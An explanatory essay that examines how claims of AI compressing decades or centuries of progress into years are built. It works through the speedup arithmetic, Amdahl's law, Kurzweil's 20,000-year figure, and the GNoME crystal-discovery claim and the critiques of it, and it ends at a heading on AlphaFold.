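# Claims that AI will compress decades of technological progress into a few years: how they are built and what they assume

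## What it means to say that a decade will hold a century of progress

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often describe a period of fast progress by matching it to a longer stretch of history. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) of Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, expect "a century in a decade". Other forecasters expect a century of progress in about a year, or three years of progress in one. People also make this comparison about work that AI has already done, by estimating how long human researchers would have needed for it. The accuracy of a comparison about finished work depends mostly on that estimate, whereas a forecast can fail because AI develops differently from what its author expected.

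An *equivalence claim* is a statement that progress over a short period equals progress over a longer period at some reference rate. The *reference rate* is the pace of progress that counts as one year's worth, such as today's pace or the average pace of the last century. The *speedup factor* is how many times faster than the reference rate progress runs at a given moment. Add up the speedup factor over the whole period and the result is the number of *equivalent years*, meaning years of progress at the reference rate:

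equivalent years = ∫₀ᵀ s(t) dt

Here s(t) is the speedup factor at time t, and T is the length of the period in calendar years. The integral is approximately what you get by multiplying each day of the period by that day's speedup factor and adding up the results.

The simplest reading of "a century in a decade" is that progress runs at a constant 10 times the baseline rate, so ten years hold 100 equivalent years. The speedup could also follow many other paths over the decade, and these give very different totals.

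| Speedup factor over ten years | Equivalent years |
| --- | --- |
| Stays at 10 throughout | 100 |
| Rises in a straight line from 1 to 10 | 55 |
| Rises by the same percentage each year, from 1 to 10 | 39 |
| Starts at 1 and doubles every two years | 89 |
| Starts at 1 and doubles every year | about 1,476 |

A forecast that research will be running ten times faster by the end of a decade is much weaker than a forecast of a century of progress within that decade. It implies about 55 years of progress at today's rate if the speed rises linearly, or about 40 if it rises exponentially.

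On the path that doubles every year, most of the progress comes near the end. The first five years hold about 45 equivalent years, while the last year alone holds about 739, half of the total. Two people can agree about everything that happens in the first six years, yet the one who stops counting there gets 91 equivalent years and the one who counts all ten gets 1,476. When a claim of this sort reaches hundreds or thousands of years, most of the total usually comes from the last few years, where the assumption of steady doubling has the least evidence behind it.

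### Four choices behind the number

Setting the formula's speedup factor requires four choices: what to count, which past rate to use as the baseline, whether that baseline stays fixed or keeps growing, and which fields speed up. Authors often leave some of these choices unstated.

Common measures of progress are discoveries, research effort, productivity and economic output. Research effort, the total work done by human researchers or their AI equivalents, tends to give the biggest numbers because it is an input that AI can multiply very quickly. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews in which five researchers from leading AI companies were asked to imagine every employee replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. That would multiply mental labour by 900, but it would not produce 900 years of progress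 in a year. The main finding was that the computing power needed for experiments would probably hold the work back. Hardware can also improve far more than productivity does. The economist Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive.

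A century of progress is a much smaller change when measured by economic output. US growth has held at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, by Jones's account, and at that rate output multiplies by about 7.2 in a century. To match that in a decade, an economy would have to grow by about 22 percent a year. Someone who counts discoveries could fairly claim a century of progress in a decade when output grew far less, because factories and hospitals take time to put discoveries to use.

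METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a survey that defined "three times faster" AI progress against an explicit past rate. It measured progress by *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If developers give a new model twice the computing power of the old one and also find methods that need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute quadruples. Forecasters estimated how likely it was that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same ratio as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. A year of progress therefore means an average year from those six, and the forecasters were judging whether AI would make at least that much progress every four months, on average.

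Because the survey compares ratios, "three times faster" implies quite steep growth. If effective compute grew tenfold a year in the reference period, it would grow a millionfold in six years. Matching that in two years would require thousandfold growth each year.

Even a stated measure of progress can be imprecise. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the AI research group Epoch AI, gives a best guess that better algorithms and data cut the computing power needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from twofold to fiftyfold. Few developers publish how much computing power their models take, and different statistical assumptions can shift some estimates by almost a factor of ten. If a year of AI progress is defined by effective compute, the amount of progress in that year is therefore also uncertain.

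The size of a century of progress also depends on whether a year's worth is fixed at today's amount or grows over time. If progress is measured by output and the economy grows 2 percent a year, a hundred additions the size of this year's would triple output. If each year's addition instead grows along with the economy, a hundred of them would multiply output by 7.2. At 20 percent growth, output would triple in about six years and reach 7.2 times its starting level in about 11. The same difference arises with technology if its pace was already rising before AI came along. If the pace doubled every 50 years, the next century would hold about 216 years of progress at today's rate, so "the next hundred years of progress" would be more than twice as much as "a hundred years at today's rate".

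The claim also depends on which fields speed up and how their speedups are combined. Suppose an economy depends equally on software research and medical research, and AI makes software research 19 times faster but does nothing for medicine. The ordinary average of 19 and 1 is 10, so ten years would hold a century of progress. The harmonic mean, an average that gives more weight to slow fields, is 1.9, so ten years would hold 19 years of progress.

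Authors disagree about which average to use. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the ordinary average, so they would accept a century of progress even if medicine stood still, provided that enough happened elsewhere. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that slow areas largely determine how fast the whole economy advances. He describes a "double bottleneck" in which slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields hold back the economy. He compares this to health, where curing one disease adds only so much to lifespan while the others remain. The right average seems to depend on what the claim counts. The ordinary average is reasonable for a tally of discoveries, because slow drug trials don't make a theorem count for less. For living standards or lifespans, Benjamin Jones has the better case.

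### Amdahl's law

A standard formula from computer engineering describes how much slow parts limit the speed of a whole system. Amdahl (1967) disputed the idea that engineers could build very fast machines by linking many processors together. About 40 percent of the instructions that computers executed were housekeeping, such as moving data around, which seemed to have to run in sequence. Amdahl thought that a specialised machine might halve the housekeeping but was highly unlikely to cut it to a third. Even with such cuts, the housekeeping alone would limit the system to five to seven times the speed of one processor, however many others engineers added.

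Amdahl's paper contains no equations. The usual formula is:

speedup = 1 / (s + p/N)

Here s is the share of the original time that cannot go any faster, p is the remaining share, and N is how many times faster that remaining part runs. As N grows without limit, the speedup approaches 1/s but never exceeds it.

Suppose a drug project takes ten years, five for design and analysis and five for tests in cells, animals and patients, with each step waiting for the one before. If AI makes the design and analysis instantaneous, the project still takes five years, so it runs only twice as fast. A field limited to that twofold speedup can fit at most 20 years of progress, measured at the earlier pace, into a decade. For a tenfold speedup, AI would have to eliminate nine of the project's ten years. Making those nine years of work ten times faster would still leave a project of 1.9 years, a speedup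 of about 5.3.

In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025), the aerospace engineer Duraisamy applies the law to commercial aviation. AI can help with wing design and simulation, but manufacturers must still build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours, satisfy regulators and set up production lines, and airlines must replace their fleets. If AI can act on perhaps 30 percent of the bottleneck, progress can speed up by a factor of at most about 1.4. The 30 percent is a guess, and Duraisamy calls the analysis simplistic, but the share would have to be about 90 percent to allow a tenfold speedup.

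The best-known objection to Amdahl's law came from within computing. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) describes how engineers at Sandia National Laboratories ran three practical physics programs on 1,024 processors. Between 0.4 and 0.8 percent of the work was serial, so Amdahl's formula predicts speedups of roughly 110 to 200, but the engineers measured 1,016 to 1,021. The prediction was too low because the formula assumes a fixed job, while people who get a bigger computer usually give it a bigger job. The Sandia engineers ran more detailed simulations, which added parallel work and left the serial part about the same size.

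Research could change in the same way. Laboratories with almost unlimited cheap AI reasoning might simulate a thousand candidate drugs before testing one and choose better experiments, as well as running their old plans faster. This weakens Amdahl's law as a limit on how much research AI can do, but it is less help to someone who wants a particular result sooner. A patient waiting for a five-year trial to end still waits five years. And a claim that AI will deliver the achievements people would otherwise have expected by some later date fixes the job in advance, much as Amdahl assumed.

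Benjamin Jones applies Amdahl's law to research budgets. In his model, a project consists of many tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and overall progress depends on the harmonic mean of the output at each task. Machines and other non-labour inputs take about a third of research spending. If all of them became infinitely productive, progress would run 2.25 times faster. Amdahl's law alone would give a factor of 1.5. The other factor of 1.5 arises because the laboratory no longer has to pay for the machine tasks and can spend that third of its budget on the human ones. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, and the rest still need equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators, progress would run only 1.44 times faster.

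The maximum speedup depends heavily on how many tasks AI takes over from people. With infinitely capable AI, handing over a quarter of the human tasks limits the speedup to a factor of 4, and handing over 90 percent limits it to a factor of 225. A tenfold speedup requires AI to take over roughly half. This is easier than cutting 90 percent of the time from a serial process, again because the laboratory can move its money to the remaining tasks, though that helps only if those tasks go faster with more money. Jones expects enormous gains in fields such as pure mathematics, where nearly all the work is thinking, and possibly modest ones in drug development or particle physics. His choice of the harmonic mean rests partly on an earlier study that estimated the strength of bottlenecks in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. In the median field, the estimate was close to the strength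 that the harmonic mean implies. But that study looked at differences between the people on research teams, so it is only indirect evidence about machines.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026; the same Charles Jones) build a similar limit into a model of the whole US economy. Total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite, because every other task is still necessary. They simulate two futures and stress that the numbers are preliminary. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. That is a speedup factor of 1.25 over a reference rate of 2 percent, so a decade at that pace holds twelve and a half years of progress at the reference rate. If AI instead makes the entire economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take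 over the last tasks still done by people.

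## Early versions: faster minds and Kurzweil's 20,000 years

The earliest equivalence claims about AI mostly left out such bottlenecks. Several authors calculated how much thinking a fast machine could do and treated that thinking as progress. The inventor Ray Kurzweil instead extended what he saw as a long historical trend. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he concluded that the 21st century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate.

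### Counting years of thought

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a whole brain emulation, meaning a detailed simulation of a human brain, that runs a million times faster than a biological one. In a passage that Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes, Bostrom gives it a thousand years of intellectual work in a single working day. The arithmetic holds up. Eight hours multiplied by a million is about 913 years of *subjective time*, the time that passes from the mind's own point of view. People don't work around the clock, so the figure is even a little modest: a million working days, at 250 a year, would take one person 4,000 years. (A smaller example in the same passage is slightly off. To a mind running 10,000 times faster than ours, Bostrom writes, a dropped teacup would take several hours to fall. From a height of one metre it would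 take about an hour and a quarter.)

Other authors made the same calculation over different periods. In *What about the Singularity?*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2006) pictures a laboratory that finishes a human-level AI at noon on a Friday, leaves for the weekend and returns at noon on Monday. At a million times human speed, the AI would have had more than 8,200 years in those 72 hours, though Kuipers thinks it would most likely have gone insane from boredom. Kurzweil writes that scientists a million times more intelligent than today's, and a million times faster, would make a century of progress in an hour. A million hours is 114 years, so the speed alone accounts for the century. The million-fold gain in intelligence adds nothing to the total, and it's hard to see how it could, since nobody knows how to convert intelligence into years of progress.

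Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, counted researchers instead of hours. Solomonoff, a pioneer of the theory of machine learning, let c stand for the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with the human community set at 1. He let x stand for the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and R for yearly spending on artificial researchers. His model has two equations:

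dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

In the first equation, spending adds artificial researchers, and does so faster as computers get cheaper. In the second, computing power per dollar, x, grows at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set A at about 0.173 so that the human community on its own would double x every four years, as he thought it was doing at the time. A community twice as large would double x in two years. More researchers make computers cheaper, and cheaper computers let the same budget buy more artificial researchers, so c reaches infinity in a finite time. This takes about 11 years if the yearly budget is a tenth of the initial cost of matching the human community with machines.

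Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point. He still thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. To convey what that would mean, he asked readers to imagine the advances of the previous hundred years, including relativity, quantum mechanics, aeroplanes, lasers and computers, all arriving in a single year.

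Solving his equations shows that the community reaches ten times its original size about 14 months before the infinity, and a hundred times only about six weeks before. The forecast therefore relies on the equations almost up to the moment when Solomonoff expected them to fail. The comparison also assumes that a hundred times as many researchers make a hundred times as much progress. Solomonoff suspected that this was too low for machines. In an afterthought to the paper, he argued that the parts of one large machine can share ideas far more fully than separate people can, so multiplying its capacity should multiply its output by much more. Using the previous century as the reference period also understates the claim. The world had far fewer scientists in 1885 than in 1985, so a hundred copies of the 1985 community ought to outdo that century in a year.

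Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, combined fast minds with self-improvement in November 1996. The economist Robin Hanson (1996), in *Re*, a reply on a mailing list, quotes the argument. Computer power doubles every two years. Once the researchers are themselves programs running on the computers, it doubles every two subjective years, and it becomes infinite four years after the machines match human researchers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

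2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

The sum is correct, but each doubling represents only two years of progress at the old rate. A day and a half before the end, the machines have made ten doublings, or 20 years of progress. They reach 50 doublings, a century of progress, about a ten-millionth of a second before the end. Even a small fixed delay would prevent this. If each generation of chips takes one month to manufacture, however fast its designers think, two years of progress always takes at least a month. Progress is then fast but finite, never exceeding 24 times the old rate, and a century of it takes about eight years.

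Hanson objected that computer power is not the same as intelligence, and that Yudkowsky needed a fuller argument that computer power would double every two subjective years. Yudkowsky later called everything he had written in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete".

The general objection to counting subjective time is that research also depends on physical processes, not just thought. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly criticizes the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone, which he calls "thinkism". He argues that no one could work out how cells age just by reading the existing literature, because the necessary data don't exist yet, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help,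 but someone has to test them against real cells and atoms, which still behave at their usual speed.

Even a little waiting for experiments greatly reduces the speedup. Suppose thinking takes 99.9 percent of the time in some field, and experiments that nobody can speed up take the other 0.1 percent. By Amdahl's law, thinking a million times faster makes the field 999 times faster. Bostrom's emulation then does about four years of work in one working day, instead of 4,000. If experiments take 50 percent of the time, it does two days of work.

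Better-chosen experiments would ease this limit, and Kelly accepts that AI would speed up science. But a thousand years of thought produces a thousand years of progress only in fields where progress depends almost entirely on thinking.

### How Kurzweil reached 20,000 years

Kurzweil bases his figure for the century on the rate of technical progress, not on how fast a mind runs. He holds that this rate is doubling about every ten years, so that by 2100 it will be 1,024 times what it was in 2000. Adding up the century's progress gives three different totals, depending on which rate is used within each decade.

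| Rate used for each decade | Calculation | Equivalent years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rate at its start | 10 × (1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512) | 10,230 |
| A rate that rises continuously | (10 / ln 2) × (1,024 − 1) | about 14,800 |
| The rate at its end | 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 1,024) | 20,460 |

If progress speeds up steadily, the continuous version is accurate. Kurzweil's number matches the last row, which applies each decade's final speed to the whole decade and so overstates the total by about 39 percent.

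Kurzweil's other figures suggest the same method. He expects a century of progress in 25 calendar years, exactly the result of ten years at double speed, ten at four times and five at eight times (20 + 40 + 40). With continuous growth, it would take 30 years. *Kurzweil's Law* (2005) summarizes a talk he gave to Long Now, a foundation that promotes long-term thinking. It gives 10,000 years of change in the next 90 and 20,000 in the next 100, close to the final-rate sums of 10,220 and 20,460. But in *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) also expects 20 years of progress between 2000 and 2014 and another 20 in the following seven years. Those figures are closer to continuous growth, which gives 12.5 years and then 6.6. The 20,000 figure appears in the same paragraph of the book, so he seems to have mixed his methods.

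An error of 39 percent hardly matters beside the effect of the doubling time. The totals below all use continuous growth.

| Time for the pace to double | Pace in 2100, compared with 2000 | Equivalent years in the century |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 years | 4 times | 216 |
| 20 years | 32 times | about 900 |
| 11 years | 545 times | about 8,600 |
| 10 years | 1,024 times | about 14,800 |
| 9 years | about 2,200 times | about 28,700 |
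| 5 years | about 1 million times | about 7.6 million |

Changing the doubling time by one year roughly halves or doubles the answer. Defending even the order of magnitude of the 20,000-year figure requires knowing the doubling time to within a year or two, and knowing that progress will keep accelerating at that pace for a century.

Kurzweil's 20,000-year figure assumes a constant doubling time, although he writes that the acceleration is itself growing exponentially. If the pace doubled every ten years until 2050 and every five years afterwards, the century would contain about 237,000 equivalent years.

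In 2001 Kurzweil also estimated that the 20th century held about 25 years of progress at the rate of 2000. Kurzweil (2004), *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* and the 2005 book all put the figure at about 20. The final-rate method gives 20 if the pace doubled every decade from 1900 onwards, while continuous growth gives 14.4. Twenty-five would make sense if doublings took longer early in the century, since the pace in the early decades would then have been closer to that of 2000. The ratio between the two centuries is more robust than either total, because it is 1,024 by any of the three methods, as long as the same one is used for both centuries.

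People who repeated the claim sometimes left out the reference rate. In the Long Now summary, the next century brings changes equivalent to "the last 20,000 years". That is a far smaller claim. If the pace has always doubled every decade, the last 20,000 years contain only about 14 years of progress at the rate of 2000, and the world would make that much progress again in a decade.

### What counts as progress

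Kurzweil's total in years requires some quantity that can be added up, but it is hard to identify which one he means. He describes progress in three ways and gives no unit for any of them. He equates the overall rate of technical progress with the "paradigm shift rate", where a paradigm shift is a fundamental change of method, such as the move from vacuum tubes to transistors. He also counts the time a new technology takes to spread. In the 2004 version, the printing press took about a century to come into wide use, while mobile phones and the web took only a few years. The same text describes evolution and technology as increasing "order", which he defines as how well information fits a purpose.

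Kurzweil's best data are about computing. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the 20th century and found that the speed available for a fixed price doubled every three years at first, every two years by mid-century and every year by 2001. This is good evidence of acceleration in computing, but it can't show that the pace of technology as a whole doubles every ten years. Better inputs also don't have to produce proportionally better results. A later post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy plots the playing strength of chess computers over more than 30 years. Computing power and algorithms both improved exponentially, while the Elo rating, the standard measure of chess skill, rose at a nearly constant rate.

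### Felten's test

In Princeton CITP's *How Much Progress?*, the computer scientist Edward Felten calculates that the 20,000-year claim implies growth of about 7 percent a year, or a doubling every ten years. If that rate had held in the past, humanity would have made as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as in all the time from a million years BC to 1992. Felten considers this impossible under any reasonable definition of progress.

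The mathematics is right. When something doubles at regular intervals, each new interval adds about as much as all the earlier ones together, just as 16 is one more than 1 + 2 + 4 + 8. Kurzweil could answer that doublings used to take longer, which would make earlier history count for more, but that helps only a little. His more generous figure for the 20th century is 25 equivalent years. If the pace doubled during the 1990s, that decade alone accounts for about seven of them, which leaves 18 for the nine decades that produced powered flight, antibiotics, nuclear energy, the transistor and the structure of DNA.

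Whether the result is absurd depends on what is counted. It is true of computing power, since machines built in any recent decade could do far more calculation than all earlier ones combined, but it is badly wrong for health. Life expectancy in the United States rose from about 47 years in 1900 to about 77 in 2000, and less than two years of that gain came in the 1990s. Felten meant human knowledge, understanding and well-being, and his objection seems decisive for those.

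### Modis and the choice of milestones

Kurzweil also supports the trend with lists of major events, from the origin of life to the computer. He plots the gap between each event and the next against how long ago the event happened. When both scales are logarithmic, the points fall close to a straight line, because the gaps shrink as the events get nearer to the present. He denies that this pattern depends on his choice of events. Fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, show it too, as do 28 "canonical milestones" that the physicist Theodore Modis made by grouping similar events from those lists.

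Modis himself drew the opposite conclusion, that change would soon start to slow. He had to assume that the milestones were equally important, because otherwise the gaps between them would not measure the pace of change. In 2002 he fitted the data with both an exponential curve, which rises forever, and a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off. He judged that the logistic curve fitted better. It puts the fastest change at around the present.

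The main problem with the choice of events is that people remember recent ones in finer detail. Using many lists doesn't remove this problem, because the people who wrote them all lived at about the same time. A historian might give the web and the mobile phone separate entries while covering ten thousand years of stone toolmaking in one. If everybody condenses the distant past in roughly this way, every list will show shrinking gaps between events, whatever the true pace of change.

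Even at face value, the milestones don't support a doubling every ten years. Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, turned Modis's gaps into rates, measured in milestones per year, and looked for the curve that fits best. An exponential does poorly, explaining about 28 percent of the variation. A hyperbola explains 99.9 percent:

milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

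On this curve, the pace in 2000 was about 4.4 times the pace in 1900, compared with 1,024 times if it had doubled every decade. The curve also avoids the absurd result Felten pointed out, because the 1990s account for only about 1.5 percent of all change since the Milky Way formed. In 2000 the pace was rising by about 3.4 percent a year, fast enough to double in 20 years. If that growth rate had continued, the 21st century would contain about 900 years of progress at the 2000 pace.

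The hyperbola can't serve as a forecast because it reaches infinity in 2029. Korotayev takes that date as a likely turning point, after which the pace of change will gradually fall. The near-perfect fit is also somewhat suspect. It spans ten billion years, but the curve allows for only about three milestones in the whole 20th century, so the fit shows little about how the pace changed from decade to decade.

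Kurzweil writes that the first twenty years of the 20th century brought more advancement than the entire 19th, but this example also fits a slower acceleration. It would be true with any doubling time of up to about 20 years, so a reader could accept it and still expect 900 equivalent years rather than 20,000.

The dates for some of the forecasts have now passed. Kurzweil agreed with a Nobel laureate that self-replicating machines built molecule by molecule were a hundred years away at the current rate of progress, and concluded that they would take 25 calendar years. Counting from 2001, that period ended in 2026, and nobody has built such a machine. In *The Singularity*, an interview from about the same time, Kurzweil expected that within a decade life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. In the United States it rose by less than two years over that decade. Two missed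 forecasts don't refute a trend, but both are in areas where progress depends on slow physical or biological work.

### Allen's complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves gave a reason to expect slower progress, which they called the "complexity brake". As scientists study natural systems more deeply, the systems become harder to understand, because each advance reveals more detail that calls for more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. Economists describe a similar tendency, called fishing out, in which each further advance needs more research effort than the last. Allen and Greaves applied the complexity brake mainly to the brain. They argued that faster computers would not be enough for human-level AI, because programmers would first need a deep scientific understanding of human thought,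 and that understanding was not growing exponentially.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a review of the book's arguments, identifies this as a key disagreement, since Kurzweil believes that the understanding needed for the software is also growing exponentially. In his reply to Allen, Kurzweil argued that the brain's design can't be as complicated as it looks, because the genome has to specify it. The compressed genome is about 50 million bytes, perhaps half of them for the brain. He concluded that the brain's trillions of connections must come from a much smaller set of patterns, repeated many times with variations.

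That argument limits how long a description of the brain's design needs to be, but not how long people will take to work it out. HIV's genome has only about 10,000 letters, yet researchers who had the full sequence in 1985 still spent decades failing to produce a vaccine. Allen and Greaves were wrong, however, that engineers would need to understand how people think before they could build highly capable AI. Engineers have since built it by training neural networks on enormous amounts of data. The brake could still slow the medicine, biology and engineering that the 20,000 years would have to include. Even stretching each doubling from 10 years to 20 would eliminate more than nine tenths of the century's progress.

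## Crystals, proteins and a hypothesis: AI results expressed as years of human work

Kurzweil and the other early authors were mostly forecasting, so they had to assume a speedup. For work that an AI system has already done, the calculation is a single division:

equivalent years = the AI's output / people's output per year

Expressing an AI result as years of human work means little unless the AI and human figures measure the same kind of output. It also matters whether people would have kept producing that output for that many years. The best-known example, an announcement about crystals, is questionable on both points.

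### How 2.2 million crystals became 800 years

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had discovered 2.2 million new crystals. Merchant and Cubuk (2023), in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, called this "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge". They didn't show the calculation, but they also reported that the Materials Project and similar efforts had found 28,000 new materials by computer over the previous decade, or 2,800 a year. At that rate, finding 2.2 million would take 786 years, which is close to their figure.

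If that is how they did it, the reference rate is the pace of earlier computer searches, and neither figure counts crystals that anyone has made.

GNoME is a neural network that estimates the energy of a crystal. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) generated candidate crystals by swapping elements in known crystals, or by starting from a chemical formula and trying random arrangements of atoms. They used the network to select promising candidates and checked those with a slower calculation based on quantum mechanics. They then trained the network on the results and repeated the process. Among candidates based on known crystals, the share of selections that passed the check rose from under 6 percent to over 80 percent over six rounds.

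A crystal counts as stable if no combination of other compounds, made from the same atoms, has lower energy. Chemists call the set of stable compounds the *convex hull*. Whether a crystal is on the hull depends on which other compounds are in the database. All 2.2 million of GNoME's crystals were stable when compared with the earlier databases, but only 381,000 were still on the hull once the team had added them all.

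The 28,000 materials from the previous decade were on the hull as it stood before GNoME, so it is fairer to compare them with the 381,000, which would have taken 136 years to find at that decade's rate.

Experimenters had independently made 736 of the structures GNoME predicted, and DeepMind was working from March 2021 database snapshots, so the matches are good evidence that GNoME can find real crystals. They don't give a success rate, because nobody had tried to make the rest. Since the experimenters worked without GNoME, the 736 are not extra discoveries that it made possible.

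The old rate was unlikely to last for 136 years, let alone 800, because other computer searches were also catching up. Of 3,182 compositions that researchers added to the Materials Project after the snapshot, 2,202 were also in GNoME's database. *AI-Driven Expansion and Application of the Alexandria Database* (2025) counted about 86,000 stable three-element compounds in Alexandria, another collection of calculated crystals. Those alone would take 31 years at the old rate of 2,800 a year.

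### What two chemists found in the list

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) asked whether the predicted compounds were novel, credible and useful. Both are experimental chemists with decades of experience discovering materials. They looked through the first 250 entries in a public selection of about 2,000, then drew ten at random from the full list of 384,870.

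All ten had a recognisable relative among crystals that experimenters had already described. But ten is a small sample, and the result is statistically compatible with as much as a quarter of the list having no known relative. Cheetham and Seshadri expected the list to contain some strikingly new compounds, but they hadn't found any.

The main problem was that the predictions didn't account for disorder. When two elements are very similar, their atoms usually mix at random over the same positions in a crystal. GNoME's calculations assume a temperature of absolute zero and a small repeating block of atoms, so they give each element its own fixed positions. One entry contains terbium, samarium, selenium and oxygen, with the terbium and samarium in separate positions. In a real sample those two metals would almost certainly mix, and the result would have the same structure as a lanthanum compound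 that chemists described in 1960.

This can greatly inflate the count. Cheetham and Seshadri point out that 14 rare-earth elements and yttrium have very similar chemistry. Fifteen interchangeable metals make 105 pairs and 455 sets of three. If a program treats every ordered arrangement of each combination as a separate candidate, one familiar structure can produce hundreds of crystals that are counted as new.

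The symmetries of the crystals across the whole list also suggest artificial ordering, which makes a crystal less symmetrical. The four most common symmetry types among GNoME's predictions, which account for about a third of the list, all lack a centre of symmetry. Among crystals known from experiments, only one of the 24 most common types lacks such a centre, and it accounts for 1 percent. Artificial ordering may also partly explain why Merchant and colleagues counted more than 45,500 new structural prototypes, whereas Cheetham and Seshadri doubted that there would be many new structure types.

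Some entries can be ruled out simply because they would not be useful. More than 18,000 contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that exist only in tiny quantities. About 23,500 more contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Cheetham and Seshadri also argue that a compound counts as a material only once it has shown some function, so in their view DeepMind had published a list of proposed compounds and no new materials.

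They did consider the overall chemical compositions credible and the underlying approach sound. They also noted that most breakthroughs in materials have come from exploring known compounds, which is a reason to want a longer list even if many entries are variations on familiar ones.

A DeepMind spokesperson told The Register that the company stood by "all claims" in its paper, according to Silicon Republic.

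Later work has mostly supported the criticism about disorder. In *Learning Crystallographic Disorder* (2025), Jakob, Walsh and colleagues trained a classifier on crystals from experiments to predict from a chemical formula whether elements would share positions. The classifier was right for 90 percent of its test set. It predicted disorder in 80 to 84 percent of GNoME's entries, compared with 39 to 47 percent of the computer-predicted entries in the Materials Project. One reason for the gap is that GNoME's compounds tend to contain more elements, which makes disorder more likely. But *AI-Driven Expansion and Application of the Alexandria Database* compares only three-element compounds and still puts the share at 59 to 65 percent for GNoME, against 35 to 39 percent for Alexandria.

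Removing the probably disordered crystals from both numbers in the division reduces the 136 years to between 41 and 45. This estimate is rough because it treats the Materials Project as typical of the earlier searches, and because Jakob and colleagues warn that GNoME's compounds differ a lot from those their classifier was trained on. They still regard such databases as invaluable, partly because an ordered model can give some idea of a disordered crystal's properties.

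### Trying to make the crystals

DeepMind published GNoME alongside a paper on the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley that makes inorganic powders. The A-Lab team reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets, which it had taken from the Materials Project and cross-checked against DeepMind's data. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray measurements and concluded that none of the compounds were new. They judged that about two thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the targets, and that chemists had already reported most of the others.

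Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, confirmed 36 successes and called four others inconclusive. They also explained that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The corrected abstract of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* gives 36 compounds from 57 targets in 17 days. This result is still impressive as automation, but it is little evidence of how many of GNoME's crystals are real and new.

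In November 2026, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues reported a stricter test in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*. They picked 34 three-element compounds on or near the convex hull from the Materials Project, Alexandria and a third database, melted the ingredients together in an electric arc, and used X-rays to see what had formed.

| Result | Compounds |
| --- | --- |
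| The predicted ordered structure | 6 |
| A different ordered structure with the same composition | 2 |
| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another mixed crystal | 1 |
| Several other substances | 11 |
| Unidentified | 4 |

Three of the eight ordered compounds were already in the literature. By the strictest standard, only three of the 34 were entirely new. Of the 31 targets that appeared in more than one of the databases, 14 were stable according to one and unstable according to another.

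These weren't GNoME's own predictions, and arc melting is only one way to make a compound, so the success rate doesn't apply directly to GNoME. Di Gianluca and colleagues note that rates also vary widely between studies. One group made 15 of 16 predicted compounds in a well-understood chemical family, while another tried 15 sulfides and selenides and made none. Better filtering of predictions might help a great deal. Of Di Gianluca and colleagues' 34 targets, eleven had a low predicted risk of disorder, a negative energy relative to the hull and a structure that would remain stable as its atoms vibrated. Eight of those eleven formed an ordered compound and none of the other 23 did, though the rule needs testing on compounds other than the ones it was based on.

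*Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) compared GNoME's structures with the main database of experimental crystals and identified seventeen that chemists had made recently. That is a very small share of the 381,000 predictions, but most of them remain untested. Attempting them all at the A-Lab's pace of 57 targets every 17 days would take one such laboratory about 311 years. *Discovery of Crystalline Inorganic Solids in the Digital Age* (Antypov, Vasylenko and colleagues, 2025) treats predictions as candidates for the laboratory and reserves the word "discovery" for making the compound. By that definition, most of GNoME's predictions are not yet discoveries.

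### AlphaFold's 80 years

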